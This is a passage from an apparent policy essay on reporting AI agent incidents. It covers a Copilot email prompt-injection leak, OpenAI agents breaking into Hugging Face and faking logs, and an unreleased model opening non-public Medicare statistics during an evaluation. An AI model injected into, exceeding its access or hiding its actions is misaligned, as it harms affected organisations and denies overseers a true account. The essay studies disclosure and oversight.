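- Activity logs contain the instructions an agent received, the information it found, its written reasoning and its actions.
- System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and any recent changes to its training or software.
- Tool records cover what each program or website allowed the agent to do, the access it had and any errors it encountered.

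A weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows why these records matter. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's confidential data. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public reports don't establish whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first would be a reliability failure and the second closer to a values failure. The logs and written reasoning could help show which it was, though written reasoning alone would not prove it.

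The framework doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. It would classify both manipulating a user into buying a product and overlooking a line in an email as cognitive errors. This is useful for engineers, who have to find where the agent went wrong, but a customer would also need to know whose interests the agent was serving.

Developers have most of these records but have little incentive to share findings that make them look bad. Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports include the model version, basic tool information and logs with private details removed. Developers should keep complete logs for investigators. How long they keep them matters because an agent's misconduct can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic, for example, normally stored customers' conversations for 30 days, or up to two years if they broke its rules.

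Services with automatic monitoring still need reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services and automated monitors caught the rest. Both methods are poor at catching failures that please users.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Most of what the public knows about the agents' hacking in 2026 comes from voluntary disclosure. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' activity going back to November 2025. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company said it was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, which used AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data.

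These disclosures can't show how often agents misbehave. Suppose each of 100 organisations was the target of one task. If the agents had carried out a million tasks, the rate would be one in 10,000, but if they had carried out a billion, it would be one in ten million. A developer that searches harder will also find more incidents. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. This could mean that its agents behaved better there, that it ran fewer such tasks, or that it missed some cases.

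Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise decline to estimate frequency from public incidents, because the record contains only what companies noticed and disclosed. A regular disclosure programme could reduce the problem by defining an incident in advance and reporting how many tasks the agents performed and how many of those the developer searched for incidents. Even then, a comparison between companies would be fair only if they used the same definition and gave their agents similar work.

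Companies also decide what outside investigators may examine. Mission Local reported that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, could study only what OpenAI's agents did between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. Their report was valuable, but the date limits excluded another break-in, on 18 June, which soon became a political scandal in Australia.

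### The agent on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The model was searching for answers during an evaluation by the company, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has said the model didn't access any personal health records.

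OpenAI had an internal record of the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at a publicly listed address. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

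The table shows how the main schemes would probably classify the breach, based on what OpenAI has disclosed.

| Scheme | Likely classification | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident, because none of the listed harms occurred | No |
| California's SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident, unless the model deceived OpenAI in a way that showed higher catastrophic risk | Probably not |
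| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | No, because it was not yet in force |
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near harm | No, reports are voluntary |
| OECD framework | A hazard, or an incident if it broke laws that protect rights | No, reports are voluntary |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by an AI system before release; intention unclear | No, it only classifies |
| Ezell and colleagues' framework | Possibly an error in decision-making; other causes unknown | No, it only makes recommendations |

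California fairly clearly would not require a report on the Medicare breach, because in the state's view the Hugging Face hack, a stronger case for reporting, did not require one. The agents in the Hugging Face hack also faked logs, whereas nothing OpenAI has disclosed about the Medicare breach suggests that the model hid its actions from the company.

Intention is harder to classify. Kwon described the breach as accidental, and OpenAI didn't want its model to enter an Australian government system, but that doesn't show whether the model recognised that the data were off limits. If it did and continued, this was a values failure. If the portal displayed no sign that the data were private, the model may only have misjudged what it was allowed to open. Investigators would need the model's instructions, its record of each attempt to reach the data, and any warnings the portal displayed to find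 out.

If California's SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 15 August. But a report to California might not have helped Australia. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the organisation whose system a model has entered.

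ChatGPT users would have learned even less. The breach would have appeared in January 2027 as part of a total that didn't name the company or the model, so a user couldn't have told whether the company responsible made a product she relied on. A useful public notice in August could have said in a few sentences that an unreleased OpenAI model had opened non-public government statistics during an evaluation, and that OpenAI had so far found no access to personal records and didn't yet know why the model had opened the statistics.

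The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI has said it would welcome. For a case like this one, the most important requirement would be to tell the affected organisation directly. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, could then have checked its own logs and closed the security gap without waiting for OpenAI to explain its model's behaviour.

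### Reporting before the cause is known

Categories based on cause are the most useful for preventing another failure. If the Medicare breach happened because the model had too much access to the internet, OpenAI can restrict that access. If training taught the model to ignore barriers, restricting access in one test won't stop the behaviour elsewhere. Knowing the cause also helps users decide what to do, as with the booking assistant's misread date and its commission.

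One objection to requiring a cause is that developers often don't know it when a report is due. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform them "even with partial information". If developers have to give a cause too early, they may wait or guess. A guess may favour the company, as Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents did before Anthropic revised it.

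The European Commission reduces this problem by asking for what went wrong and the likely cause in an initial report, and for the definitive root cause in a final report. Reports under the OECD and CSET frameworks are meant to include more detail from the start, such as whether human error or excessive reliance on the system contributed. Detailed categories make reports easier to compare, but they also encourage developers to choose a cause before they have tested it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that companies may give vague answers to open-ended questions unless an investigation follows.

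California law allows developers to amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require it, so a developer could file an early account and never correct it. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An honest early mistake should carry little legal risk, so developers have less reason to withhold a report for fear of liability.

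On balance, a duty to report should depend on actions that a developer can confirm quickly. Whether an agent entered someone else's computer without permission is usually easier to establish than whether it intended to deceive anyone. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the incident. The notice could list possible causes, each labeled as suspected or confirmed, much as in the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme. In the fuller report, due by a fixed deadline, the developer would have to give the evidence for the cause or explain why it remained unknown.

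A rule that covers only serious actions, such as break-ins, need not add much work. OpenAI notified about 100 organisations, which averages about nine a month over the 11 months its review covered. Requiring a report for every wrong chatbot answer would produce far too many to investigate.

A rule about break-ins would still miss the booking assistant's commission, because each booking would look normal. The company would have to rerun requests without the commission to find anything to report, and has little reason to unless a regulator requires it.
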